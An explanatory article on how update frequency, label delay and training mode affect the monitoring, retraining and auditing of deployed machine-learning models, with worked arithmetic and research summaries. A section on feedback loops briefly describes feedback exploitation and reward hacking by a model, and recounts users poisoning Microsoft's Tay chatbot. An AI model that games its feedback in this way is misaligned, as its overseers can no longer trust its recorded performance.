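# Update frequency and label delay in the oversight of deployed AI models

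## How update frequency, label delay and training mode shape a deployed model

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters, numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Deployment means using the model on live cases, such as ranking posts or scoring loan applications. Because the world keeps changing after the parameters are set, organisations commonly keep training the model and releasing new versions while it is in use. Some release a new version every few months. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has released a new version of its coding model every five hours, and ByteDance updates its recommender system Monolith by the minute.

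Evidence about how well a version performed arrives on a different schedule from new releases. A website's operator knows within seconds whether a visitor clicked on a recommendation. A bank may wait weeks for confirmation that a payment was fraudulent, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. A team that releases new versions faster than it gets this evidence is changing its model without fully knowing how earlier versions performed.

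### From one output to the next version

Suppose an online shop uses a model that outputs, at the moment of sale, the probability that the customer will return the goods within the 14 days the shop allows. The customer then keeps or returns the goods, and that outcome supplies the *label*, the correct answer or human judgement that becomes known later and that the shop uses to score the output or train the model. The shop stores the sale with its label and trains the model on it. Training produces a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model's parameters at one moment. Engineers test the checkpoint and, if it does well enough, release it to the website, where it produces the next outputs and the cycle repeats.

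Testing and release often proceed in stages. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who maintain deployed models in fields from finance to autonomous vehicles. Ten described releasing a new version to a small share of users first and to everyone later. Some teams begin with a shadow stage, in which the new version runs on live cases but users see only the current version's outputs. Shadow stages do not work for recommenders, because users cannot react to recommendations they never see. Several engineers also keep earlier versions so that they can perform a *rollback*, which means replacing a released version with an earlier one.

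A return gives the shop its label immediately, perhaps on day three, but the shop cannot be sure that a customer has kept the goods until the end of day 14. It therefore has to choose a *waiting window*, the time it waits for a label before it trains on an example. If it waits the full 14 days, its labels are correct but two weeks old. If it waits one day, it has to enter most sales as *provisional negatives*, examples it treats as negative because their positive label has not yet arrived, and some of those goods will come back. The absence of a return also gives the shop some information while it waits. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026), a theoretical paper on late labels, gives a similar example in its introduction, in which an online customer who has not bought by day 7 is less likely to buy at all.

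A team can also avoid the wait by using a *proxy signal*, which is quick feedback, such as a click or a thumbs-up, used in place of the slower outcome that matters. The shop might count visits to its returns page.

### Update interval, label delay and training mode

The *update interval*, U, is the time between consecutive versions of a model reaching its users; a short interval means a high update frequency. The *label delay*, D, is the time between a model's output and the arrival of its label. Researchers who work on data streams also call D "verification latency". *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) uses this term and treats a label that never arrives as having an infinite delay. D can be the same for every example or vary at random. For the shop, D is 14 days for every example, provided the shop always waits until the window ends.

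Neither the update interval nor the label delay determines how the model trains. In *batch training*, a team trains on a stored set of data and then releases a finished version. In *continuous training*, the model keeps training during deployment as new data arrive, and the team may release the results at once or at intervals. Updates can be frequent or infrequent in either mode. For example, a team can run a batch job every hour, or train a model continuously and release a checkpoint once a quarter, after a review.

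Even in ordinary practice, a company can train models much more often than it releases them. In *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021) examined up to four months of activity in 3,000 Google pipelines, the automated chains of steps that turn incoming data into a finished model. Most pipelines trained about one model a day. The average was seven a day, and 1.12% of pipelines trained more than 100. Only about one training run in four or five led to a release. A new model might go unreleased because it did no better than its predecessor, because it failed an automatic check (about half the pipelines had checks that could block a release), or because the release system limited how often it accepted a new version. If a pipeline releases one model in four, its update interval is on average four times as long as its training interval, and only the update interval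 affects users.

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) varied the retraining schedule and the training mode separately in 3,933 simulated runs on one artificial data stream and two built from real records of network intrusions and loan defaults. A simple linear model was either frozen between full retrainings or also updated after every example. Halfway through each stream, the relation between inputs and correct answers began to change. When the model was frozen between retrainings, its accuracy after the change varied by 15 to 55 percentage points depending on the schedule, and retraining at regular intervals beat waiting for an alarm unless the change kept reversing. When the model was also updated after every example, no schedule beat never fully retraining by a margin Dasari considered practically significant.

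That looks like a strong case for continuous training, with two reservations. Each adjustment in Dasari's second mode went live at once, so the experiment measures the combined effect of continuous training and the shortest possible update interval. Every label also arrived immediately. If labels arrive two weeks late, a model that adjusts after every example is learning from conditions two weeks old, and Dasari's result doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain.

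### How old the newest information is

Some simple arithmetic shows what a late label does. Assume that training takes negligible time, that releases come at regular intervals and that every label arrives after exactly D. At the moment of release, the newest labelled example behind the new version is D old. It goes on ageing while that version is in service, reaches an age of D + U just before the next release, and drops back to D when the next version takes over. Plotted against time, the age forms a sawtooth between D and D + U, with an average of

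D + U/2.

Engineers who study communication networks define the average age of information in the same way, as the area under a sawtooth curve divided by the time the curve covers. *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (2015) explains the calculation.

A similar argument gives the number of updates that a team releases without evidence. A version goes live and produces its first outputs immediately. The first labels on those outputs arrive after a time D, and by then the team has released about

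D/U

further updates. With a label delay of 14 days, the two formulas give these values:

| Update interval | Average age of the newest labelled information | Updates released before the first label on a version arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly (30 days) | 29 days | about 0.5 |
| Daily | 14.5 days | 14 |
| Hourly | about 14 days | 336 |

Moving from monthly to daily updates halves the age of the information. Moving from daily to hourly updates reduces it by less than 12 hours, because the label delay already accounts for nearly all of the age. It also multiplies the number of unexamined updates by 24. Hourly releases won't give a team much fresher labels, but the team may still want them for other reasons, such as repairing faults quickly or using proxy signals that arrive immediately.

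The monthly schedule also lets the team compare the current version with its replacement before deciding whether to switch. When the replacement falls due on day 30, the team has labels for the first 16 days of the current version's outputs. On the daily schedule, a version's first label arrives 13 days after the version is replaced.

Training takes time, and the old version stays in service until the new one is ready. If the team freezes its data when a training run starts, the length of the run adds directly to the age of the model's newest information. Shankar and colleagues interviewed an engineer on recommender systems who described runs of three to four hours, each starting as soon as the last had finished. Even with instant labels, the newest information in that system would be four and a half to six hours old on average. Xin and colleagues put the mean training time in Google's pipelines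 at 168 hours, which would add a week to every age in the table.

Shisher and Sun (2022) showed in *How Does Data Freshness Affect Real-time Supervised Learning?* that a model's error need not rise steadily as its inputs, such as frames from a car's camera, get older. Something similar could hold for labels. Where shopping follows a weekly rhythm, last Saturday's sales may predict this Saturday's better than Thursday's do. The formula gives the age of the information, but the effect of that age on error depends on the kind of change the model faces.

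### Delays in working systems

The interviews by Shankar and colleagues are still useful evidence of these intervals in practice, though they date from 2022 and 18 engineers are too few to support averages. An engineer in finance reported that feedback took at least two weeks to arrive and sometimes never came, so a fault might go unnoticed for two weeks. Two engineers who had worked on recommender systems did not face this delay, because users clicked on a suggestion or dismissed it almost at once. Another, who worked on language processing, had spent two to three years setting up a process for people to label live data by hand to get around the delay.

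Retraining intervals ranged from an hour to several months, and none of the engineers reported a scientific procedure for choosing one. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), the fuller account of the same interviews, quotes an engineer at a financial technology company who described the choice as "finger to the wind". The engineers had little research to draw on, as few papers directly address the trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of a stale model's mistakes, according to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025).

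Label delays also caused faults. One team ignored the delay during training, so its model was trained to use information that had not yet arrived in live use. In pipelines that retrained daily, a shortage of new labels could make the retraining fail. Even so, several engineers, including the one in finance with the two-week delay, were not worried about gradual change in their data because they thought frequent retraining dealt with it. That is reasonable if the data change little in two weeks, but retraining would not protect the model well against a sudden change.

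Late and missing labels are still a problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring research, lists unavailable labels among the problems that practitioners report most often when they try to detect faults.

### Drift, feedback exploitation and audit

The two intervals and the training mode affect three things that matter for oversight. The first is how far the model falls behind when its inputs, or the right answers to them, change over time. This change is called *drift*, and it can be sudden. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022), a survey of case studies, cites the turbulence in finance during the 2008 crisis. In the shop, drift might come with the Christmas season, when people buy presents that the recipients return. Sales from the second week of December get their labels in the last week, too late to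 improve the estimates for anything sold before Christmas, however often the shop updates its model.

A deployed model's feedback can easily go wrong because its outputs often shape the data on which it is next trained, creating a *feedback loop*. If a shop stops offering shoes to customers its model rates as likely to return them, it never learns which of those customers would have kept the shoes. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs.

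*Feedback exploitation* occurs when a model or a person raises the recorded feedback without improving what it is meant to measure. If a shop ranks its goods by clicks, for example, a product with a misleading photograph will rise in the ranking, and the shop will record the extra clicks well before the extra product returns. Feedback exploitation is usually called *reward hacking* when it is done by a model trained with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score.

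People can also exploit a feedback loop by corrupting the data a model learns from. Paleyes and colleagues describe Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that was designed to improve its language by learning from its conversations. Users flooded it with malicious messages, and within 16 hours of its release a troubling share of its posts were abusive. Monthly batch training would have given Microsoft time to review the messages before Tay learned from them.

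The third effect is on *audits*, which examine what a model did, which version did it and what changed between versions. Suppose a customer complains about a decision the shop's model made three weeks ago. If the shop updates the model monthly, the current version or the one before it probably made the decision. If it updates hourly, it has released about 504 versions since, and it can answer the complaint only if it recorded which version served which customer and kept a copy. Records alone may not be enough. The history of a single pipeline at Google could contain almost 7,000 linked steps and files, and Xin and colleagues concluded that people may need special tools to make sense of such histories. Rollback is difficult too, because the team has to know which earlier versions were sound. With hourly updates and a 14-day label delay, the latest 336 versions have no labels.

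### Why an accuracy figure hides the timings

The usual measure of a model's quality shows little of this. Researchers commonly evaluate models on data streams by "test-then-train", scoring the model on each new example and then training it on the same example. This method assumes that every label arrives without delay, which *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a study of streams with late labels, describes as a strong assumption. Under that assumption D is zero, so researchers have no reason to report it.

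Missing labels can distort a deployed model's score as well as delay it. Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that evaluating a model only on examples with known labels can bias the result, because those examples may differ from the rest. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted, so its model is scored only on cases that the model selected.

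Accuracy can also change even if the model's skill stays the same. Say the shop's model flags 80% of the purchases that customers return and clears 95% of those they keep. If customers return 10% of purchases, its accuracy is 93.5%. If they return 30% after Christmas, its accuracy falls to 90.5%, although it recognises each kind of purchase as well as before. Prati and de Faria therefore recommend tracking the two rates separately. However, a global survey of 188 practitioners, cited in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), found that most models in use are not monitored.

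Even when an accuracy figure exists, its date can mislead. If the shop updates its model hourly and today reports an accuracy of 93.5%, based on the latest full week of labelled sales, that figure covers about 168 versions of the model, the most recent of which was replaced almost two weeks ago.

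## Image streams with late labels: how much accuracy a delay costs

A team may know that its model's newest labelled data is two weeks old but not know how many extra mistakes the delay causes. Theorists have proved limits on this extra error for simple kinds of model, and experimenters have measured it for image classifiers by deliberately delaying labels.

### Regret with late labels

The theory belongs to *online learning*, the study of algorithms that predict and learn in rounds. In each round the algorithm makes a prediction, receives the label, incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and adjusts its parameters. Its *regret* after T rounds is

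(its total loss) − (the total loss of the best fixed predictor).

The best fixed predictor is the unchanging rule, from a permitted set, that would have done best over all T rounds. Nobody can identify it until the rounds are over. With immediate labels, standard algorithms keep their regret to about √T, ignoring constant factors, so regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

Now suppose that every label arrives d rounds late. Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, handled a fixed delay by running d + 1 separate copies of an ordinary algorithm that take turns. With a delay of two rounds, copy A predicts in rounds 1, 4 and 7, copy B in rounds 2, 5 and 8, and copy C in rounds 3, 6 and 9. The label for round 1 arrives at the end of round 3, just before copy A has to predict again, so no copy ever works with a label missing. The price is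 that each copy learns from only a third of the rounds. If the ordinary algorithm's regret over n rounds is at most √n, each of the d + 1 copies has regret of at most √(T/(d + 1)), and together they have at most

(d + 1) × √(T/(d + 1)) = √((d + 1)T).

No algorithm can guarantee far fewer mistakes than splitting the data like this, even though the split looks wasteful. If an opponent changes the right answer only once every d + 1 rounds, each block of rounds ends before its first label can help. The algorithm therefore has to guess for a whole block at a time, and a wrong guess causes d + 1 mistakes.

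Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extended the method to delays that vary. Their algorithm gives each round to a copy that is not waiting for a label, and creates a new copy if all of them are waiting. They also found that delay multiplies regret in an *adversarial* problem, where the theory assumes nothing about how the right answers arise, but only adds to regret in a *stochastic* problem, where every case is an independent draw from the same distribution. The amount added is roughly the largest number of labels outstanding at any time. Delay does less harm in the stochastic case because the distribution never changes, so a label from 100 rounds ago is as informative as one from the last round. An algorithm whose labels arrive 100 rounds late is only 100 labels behind, and this matters less as labels accumulate.

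Keeping 101 copies of a large model would be expensive. Quanrud and Khashabi (2015) showed in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* that one copy is enough for a broad class of problems. They studied online gradient descent, which shifts the parameters after each label in the direction that reduces the loss. If it applies each correction when the label arrives, its regret is of order √S, where S is the sum of the delays over all rounds. An immediate label counts as a delay of 1, so S equals T when nothing is late. A late correction does harm because it is based on parameters that have since moved. Quanrud and Khashabi prove their result by adding up how far the other corrections moved the parameters in the meantime.

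Take T = 10,000 rounds and a delay of d = 100, again leaving out constant factors:

| Problem | Bound on regret | Regret per round | Rounds needed to reach 0.01 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Delay of 100, stochastic | 200 | 0.02 | about 26,200 |
| Delay of 100, adversarial | 1,005 | 0.10 | 1,010,000 |

In the adversarial case, the sum S is 101 × 10,000 = 1,010,000, and its square root gives a bound of 1,005, the same as for the 101 copies taking turns. Using the sum helps when delays are uneven. If 9,900 labels arrive immediately and 100 arrive 100 rounds late, S is 20,000 and the bound falls to 141. The bound for a pool of copies depends on the largest number of labels outstanding, so it stays at 1,005 if the late labels all belong to consecutive rounds.

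### Regret when the right answers change

Low regret does not guarantee few mistakes under drift, because regret is measured against the best fixed predictor, which may itself be bad. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 5,000 rounds and "no" for the next 5,000. A predictor that switched answers after round 5,000 would make no mistakes, but any fixed answer is wrong half the time. An algorithm with zero regret can therefore make 5,000 mistakes, and one with a regret of 1,005 can make 6,005.

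*Dynamic regret* replaces the fixed predictor with a sequence of predictors that may change from round to round. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, measure how much the sequence changes by its path length P, the sum of the distances between each predictor and the next. They run several copies of gradient descent with different learning rates, since fast drift calls for larger corrections, and give more weight to the copies that do better as their late results come in. For a fixed delay, dynamic regret is then of order

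√((d + 1) × T × (P + 1)),

and in the worst case no algorithm can improve on that order.

This formula multiplies the effects of delay and drift. With T = 10,000, drift alone with a path length of 100 gives a bound of 1,005, and so does a delay of 100 rounds alone. Together they give 10,100, which is more than the number of rounds, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. A team can tolerate either late labels or rapid drift far more easily than both at once.

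When labels arrive out of order, as they do when one customer returns a coat on day three and another on day 13, Wan and colleagues' bound treats every label as if it had the longest delay. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that depends instead on the total delay, whatever the order of arrival.

These guarantees all assume a convex loss, which has no suboptimal local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. Deep neural networks don't satisfy that assumption, so experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy an image classifier loses when labels arrive late.

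### The experiment of Csaba and colleagues

Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers continuously on streams of dated photographs and varied only the label delay. Each time step had five parts:

1. A batch of new images arrives without labels.
2. The model predicts a label for each image.
3. The labels for the batch from d steps earlier arrive.
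4. The experimenters score the new predictions against the true labels, which they keep from the model until d steps have passed.
5. The model trains on the images labelled so far, and may also use the unlabelled ones, within a fixed compute budget.

The updated model makes the next step's predictions, so the update interval is always one step. Every label arrives complete after exactly d steps, so the experimenters don't have to choose a waiting window or assign provisional negative labels.

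In both main datasets, the task is to identify where a photograph was taken. CLOC (Continual Localization) has 39 million images from 2007 to 2014, and the model chooses among 712 regions. CGLM (Continual Google Landmarks) has 430,000 images of 10,788 landmarks. The published version adds satellite images (FMoW) and American school portraits (Yearbook). The model is ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, with a memory of about 524,000 labelled images. In plain training, each update mixes the newest labelled batch with random images from this memory. The compute budget C is the number of updates the model may make per step.

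The first version of the paper, *Label Delay in Continual Learning* (2023), and the published one give different accuracies for plain training:

| Dataset and version | No delay | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC, first version | 14.8% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| CLOC, published | 20.2% | 15.8% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| CGLM, first version | about 18% | 13.4% | 12.5% | 12.0% |
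| CGLM, published | 24.2% | 16.3% | 15.3% | 14.8% |
| FMoW, published | 63.0% | 60.5% | 57.8% | 55.6% |

The published figures are higher than those in the first version, but the pattern is the same. On CLOC, the longest delay removes 38% of the undelayed accuracy in the first version and 42% in the published one. The first ten steps of delay lower accuracy on CLOC by 4.4 points, and the next 90 lower it by another 4.1. On CGLM, almost all of the loss comes in the first ten steps. The worst-case bound has a different shape, since √(d + 1) rises far more between d = 10 and d = 100 than between d = 0 and d = 10.

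Part of the accuracy lost to a short delay probably came from repeating recent labels rather than from recognizing places. CLOC's 39 million images, in batches of 128, make about 305,000 steps over eight years. If the photographs came in evenly, ten steps would last a little over two hours, and the look of a city hardly changes in that time. Csaba and colleagues cite earlier work showing that images with the same label arrive in bursts, as when a tourist uploads an album. Without a delay, a model can therefore score well by repeating recent labels without using the image, a shortcut that a short delay removes.

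Yearbook is a clearer case of drift. The model classifies portraits as male or female, and delays of 10, 50 and 100 steps correspond to about 3, 17 and 34 years. In the 1970s, when many more boys wore long hair or afros, accuracy fell with or without a delay. The undelayed model recovered quickly, and the model with a three-year delay took about as long to recover from a deeper fall. Accuracy fell further still with delays of 17 and 34 years, and the 34-year model was the last to recover.

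### Compute, unlabelled images and old images

More compute did not reliably make up for the delay. In the first version, raising the number of updates per step from one to eight restored the CLOC model's undelayed accuracy at a delay of 10 steps, but not at 50 or 100. On CGLM, the delayed model with eight times the compute was more accurate than the undelayed one at every delay, but the undelayed model was still on its original budget. The published version compares the two at equal budgets. On CLOC with a 100-step delay, extra updates barely helped. On CGLM, they raised accuracy at about the same rate whether or not labels were delayed by more than a step, so the gap remained.

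The newest images arrive before their labels, so Csaba and colleagues also tried 12 methods that learn from unlabelled images. Self-supervised methods train the network to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same picture. Pseudo-labelling uses the model's own guesses as temporary labels. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model on the latest images just before it predicts, typically to make its predictions more confident. At equal compute, none was reliably better than plain training on late labels. On CLOC at a delay of 10 steps, plain training reached 15.8% accuracy, the best self-supervised method 14.6%, pseudo-labelling 14.5% and test-time adaptation 11.9%. A few methods gained up to 2.3 points on Yearbook.

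Unlabelled images can still be useful when compute is not the constraint. A self-supervised update takes about twice as much compute as a plain one. When that difference was ignored and five updates of either kind were allowed per step, the best self-supervised method reached 9.6% accuracy on the first tenth of CLOC, against 7.5% for plain training. A team with spare compute and scarce labels might reasonably choose self-supervised updates, even though the main results favour plain training.

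The method that did help uses new images only to choose which old ones to train on again. For each new image, the model predicts a label, finds stored images whose true label matches the prediction, and favours those whose internal representation is most similar. It then trains on these in place of the newest labelled batch, with almost no extra computation. On CGLM, this recovered all the accuracy lost to a delay of 10 steps and 87% of that lost to a delay of 100. On CLOC, it recovered 33% and 16% at the same delays. Many CLOC photographs, such as close-ups of flowers, contain no clue to where they were taken, so similar old photographs don't help the model predict the location.

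There are two reasons to interpret the recovery on CGLM cautiously. First, simply replacing the newest labelled batch with random old images also raised accuracy considerably, which suggests that much of the loss came from training too hard on a batch the delay had made stale. Second, the comparison is with an undelayed model trained in the plain way, and better rehearsal might have improved that model too.

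On Yearbook, the method gained almost nothing. Csaba and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset and the difficulty of predicting fashions. Another, more basic obstacle is that most old portraits of students with long hair are labelled "female", so rehearsing them teaches the model an association that has just become outdated.

Real delays are also less regular than these. Csaba and colleagues note on their project page for *Label Delay in Continual Learning* that images can accumulate faster than people label them, so some never get labels. The choice of which images to label then affects what the model learns.

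### What a team can monitor before labels arrive

While a team waits for labels, it can still monitor the model's inputs and outputs. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as running on two clocks. Measures that need labels, such as accuracy, stop at the newest labelled example, while measures of the inputs are up to date. The online shop waits two weeks for an accuracy figure, but it can see a sudden rise in orders from a new country the same day.

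The simplest check compares recent inputs with those from a reference period. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) does this using the model's internal representations of the inputs. It also tracks the model's confidence through the entropy of its output probabilities, which rises as the model spreads probability over more answers.

A team can go further and estimate the error rate itself. If a model is well calibrated, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, an average confidence of 92% implies an error rate of about 8%. The team can also take several models that fit the old data about equally well and count how often they disagree on new cases. Both methods depend on assumptions that drift can break. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out that purely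 label-free monitors need assumptions about calibration to control false alarms. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) develops a monitor based on disagreement and proves that it detects deterioration only under certain assumptions about how the data change.

Inputs can also change without harming performance. Dasari examined a set of 590,000 card transactions in which 190 of 428 input features had shifted between the first half and the second. The model's performance did not consistently get worse, so Dasari dropped the dataset from the study. An alarm on the inputs would have led the team to look for a problem they could not confirm with the labels.

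The opposite failure, missing a real decline in accuracy, is unavoidable. Suppose a manufacturer changes the cut of a jacket but not its photograph or description. The same customers buy it, and the shop's model still gives each sale a 10% chance of return, but 30% of the jackets now come back. A label-free monitor uses only the inputs and the model's outputs. If the model and the distribution of inputs are unchanged, the outputs and any statistic calculated from this data also have the same distribution as before, so no such statistic can reveal the decline. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about changes of this kind, and cites proofs that nobody can predict a model's deterioration with certainty from unlabelled data alone.

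Sadeghian and colleagues corrupted the inputs of a data stream and ran a filter that checks inputs without labels. The filter caught 99.9% of a blatant corruption but only 0.5% of a subtler one, which they had designed to evade it and which raised the error rate by 4.1 percentage points. A detector that tracked errors flagged the subtler corruption, but only 4,167 examples after it began.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* uses the model's predictions as stand-in labels for a large set of cases, then corrects the resulting estimate with a small labelled sample. For example, suppose the stand-in labels put an image classifier's error rate at 8%. On 200 images that people have labelled, the stand-in labels give an error rate of 9%, while the true labels give 14%. Adding the five-point difference to the original 8% gives a corrected estimate of 13%.

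Lamaakal and colleagues instead request labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit exceeds a threshold, the system stops answering by itself, hands cases to people and prepares to retrain or roll back. In tests on tissue scans, other images and artificial data, this kept unsafe operation close to zero. The method works only where someone can supply a label quickly on request, as an expert can for a tissue scan. It would not work for predicting whether a borrower will repay in three years, because the outcome isn't known yet.

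### Retraining decisions with late labels

Once a team suspects drift, it has to decide whether to retrain on the labels it has or wait for better evidence. In Dasari's simulations, retraining on a fixed schedule usually worked better than retraining when an alarm went off. An alarm triggered when recent errors passed a threshold used 66–77% of its permitted retrainings on random noise before the real change came. A more conservative statistical detector often missed gradual change. Dasari expects late labels to make alarms perform even worse.

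Fixed schedules are a strong default compared with simple alarms, but more elaborate policies may do better. *When to retrain a machine learning model* proposes forecasting the model's future performance, along with the forecast's uncertainty, and weighing the expected loss against the cost of retraining. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which action works best in each situation, to choose between retraining and holding off. With late labels, a cautious version of it beat common rules of thumb and a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings.

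Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy that retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has measurably fallen. If there are signs of drift but the other conditions aren't met, it alerts an engineer. Each new model goes through a trial on live cases, and the policy rolls it back if it does worse than the old one. The researchers ran the policy on 13 data streams with labels arriving 800 examples late. They had predicted that it would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, but it did. When one retraining counted as no more than one wrong prediction, retraining constantly or at every alarm gave the best average result on every stream. The cautious policy clearly beat both of these, and never retraining, on only four streams, and only when each retraining counted as a fairly large number of wrong predictions. On a stream of forest-cover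 records, for instance, that number had to be between 146 and 1,706.

Timing seems to explain part of the difference. A full cycle of the cautious policy takes about 6,390 examples, and a quarter of that is spent on two waits for labels during the trial. On a stream of insect-sensor data whose changes came at least 25,497 examples apart, the cautious policy had time to respond and did better than the policy of retraining at every alarm. It did better on two of the three streams where changes were far enough apart. On the four where they were not, it did worse on three and showed no clear difference on the other. Seven streams are too few to settle the matter, and one of the favourable results reversed when the researchers used a different kind of model.

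When retraining needed few resources, removing the trial improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. A trial cannot finish until its labels arrive, and the old model stays in use in the meantime, so testing a new version before everyone gets it worsens results more when labels are late.

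## Twitter's advertising model: fresh data with unfinished labels

A trial that waits for labels is seldom practical in advertising, because the ads change too quickly. In 2019 Twitter used a model to estimate the probability that a given user would click on a given video ad. Many advertisers paid only for clicks or similar actions, so Twitter needed this probability to work out what showing the ad was worth. New campaigns started every hour, and a training set of last week's ads contained little information about them.

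*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes the dilemma this created. A user may click a minute, an hour or a day after an ad appears, so Twitter, like the online shop, had to choose how long to wait before labelling an ad as unclicked. Waiting would make the model stale and force Twitter to store every example in the meantime. Training immediately, with each ad counted as unclicked until a click arrived, would teach the model click rates that were too low.

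Ktena and colleagues report that internal results showed even a five-minute delay in updates could be very damaging, but they give no figures. In their live tests, a new version of the model came out every ten minutes. Ignoring training time, the newest example the model had trained on was therefore about five minutes old on average with no waiting window, and would have been about ten minutes old with a five-minute wait.

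The dilemma is worse for purchases, which take longer than clicks. Advertisers call a purchase, or another action they want from the user, a *conversion*. They credit it to an ad only if it comes within an *attribution window*, often between one day and 30 days after the click. A click without a conversion becomes a certain negative only when that window closes. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*, give the share of conversions that had arrived by various times on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo:

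| Time since the click | Taobao | Criteo |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 61% | 42% |
| 12 hours | 74% | 56% |
| 1 day | 78% | 61% |
| 3 days | 85% | 71% |
| 7 days | 91% | 81% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% |

About half the conversions arrive almost at once, while the last fifth on Criteo takes more than three further weeks.

### Chapelle's model of the delay

In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, Chapelle (2014) proposed training two models together. One estimates p, the probability that a click will ever lead to a conversion. The other estimates how long the conversion will take if it comes. Chapelle assumed that this delay follows an exponential distribution, so the probability that an eventual conversion has not happened by time t after the click is e^(−λt), and the average delay is 1/λ. Both p and λ depend on the user and the ad.

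Training adjusts the two models until they make the observed data as probable as possible. For a click that converted after a delay d, the likelihood is

p × λe^(−λd).

For a click that has not converted after time t, it is

(1 − p) + p × e^(−λt),

because either the user will never convert or the conversion is still to come.

If p is 20% and the average delay is two days, a click that has gone an hour without a conversion still has a 19.7% chance of converting. After two days the chance is 8.4%, and after ten days it is 0.2%. A recent click without a conversion therefore has almost no effect on the estimate of p, while an old one counts as nearly a full negative. After training, the system keeps the model of p and discards the model of the delay.

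The exponential assumption is a weak point. If a single exponential matched the 42% of Criteo conversions that arrive within 30 minutes, practically all of them would arrive within 12 hours, but only 56% do. Chapelle's model is more flexible because λ varies between users and ads, but the delays for one kind of ad may not be exponential either. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, dropped the assumption and predicted conversions better on a real dataset. Computation is another difficulty, since publishers need to re-estimate conversion probabilities quickly and often, as *Display advertising* (2017) notes. It proposes a method that needs less computation, which first treats every click's current status as final and then reduces the resulting bias.

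Storage was the obstacle to using Chapelle's method at Twitter. The method requires a record of how long each ad has gone without a click, so Twitter would have had to save repeated snapshots of the same examples.

### How Twitter corrected the labels

Twitter's method ignores the length of the delay. Every ad enters the training stream as a negative as soon as it appears. If the user clicks, the same example enters again as a positive, and the earlier negative stays in the stream.

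Suppose Twitter shows 1,000 ads and users click on 100 of them. The stream contains 1,000 negatives and 100 positives, so the apparent click rate is 100/1,100, or 9.1%, when the true rate is 10%. If users click on 500, the apparent rate is 500/1,500, or 33%, when the true rate is 50%. In general, a true rate p appears as

b = p/(1 + p).

Ktena and colleagues tested two ways to correct this. The simpler one trains an ordinary model on the stream and converts its output with the inverse formula,

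p = b/(1 − b).

Dividing the share of positives by the share of negatives gives the number of clicks per ad shown, because each ad contributes exactly one negative.

The other method is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of its true frequency to its frequency in the stream. The weight for positives is p divided by p/(1 + p), which is 1 + p. Negatives make up 1 − p of the true data and 1/(1 + p) of the stream, so their weight is (1 − p)(1 + p). At a true rate of 10%, the 100 positives have a total weight of 110 and the 1,000 negatives a total weight of 990, so positives make up 10% of the combined weight, matching the true rate.

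Nobody knows p in advance, so the method uses the model's current estimate instead. Training still reduces the error in that estimate. If the estimate is 5% when the truth is 10%, the weighted data have a click rate of 9.5%, so training raises the estimate. When the estimate reaches 9.5%, the weighted rate is 9.95%. Ktena and colleagues show that training stops changing the estimate only when it equals p.

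A supplement to the paper derives different weights, 1 for positives and 1 − p for negatives. Both sets of weights give the same balance between positives and negatives for any one ad, but they give ads different amounts of influence. With the original weights, 1,000 showings of an ad have a total weight of 1,500 if its click rate is 50% and 1,100 if its click rate is 10%. With the supplement's weights, both totals are 1,000, so the duplicate entries no longer give extra influence to ads with higher click rates.

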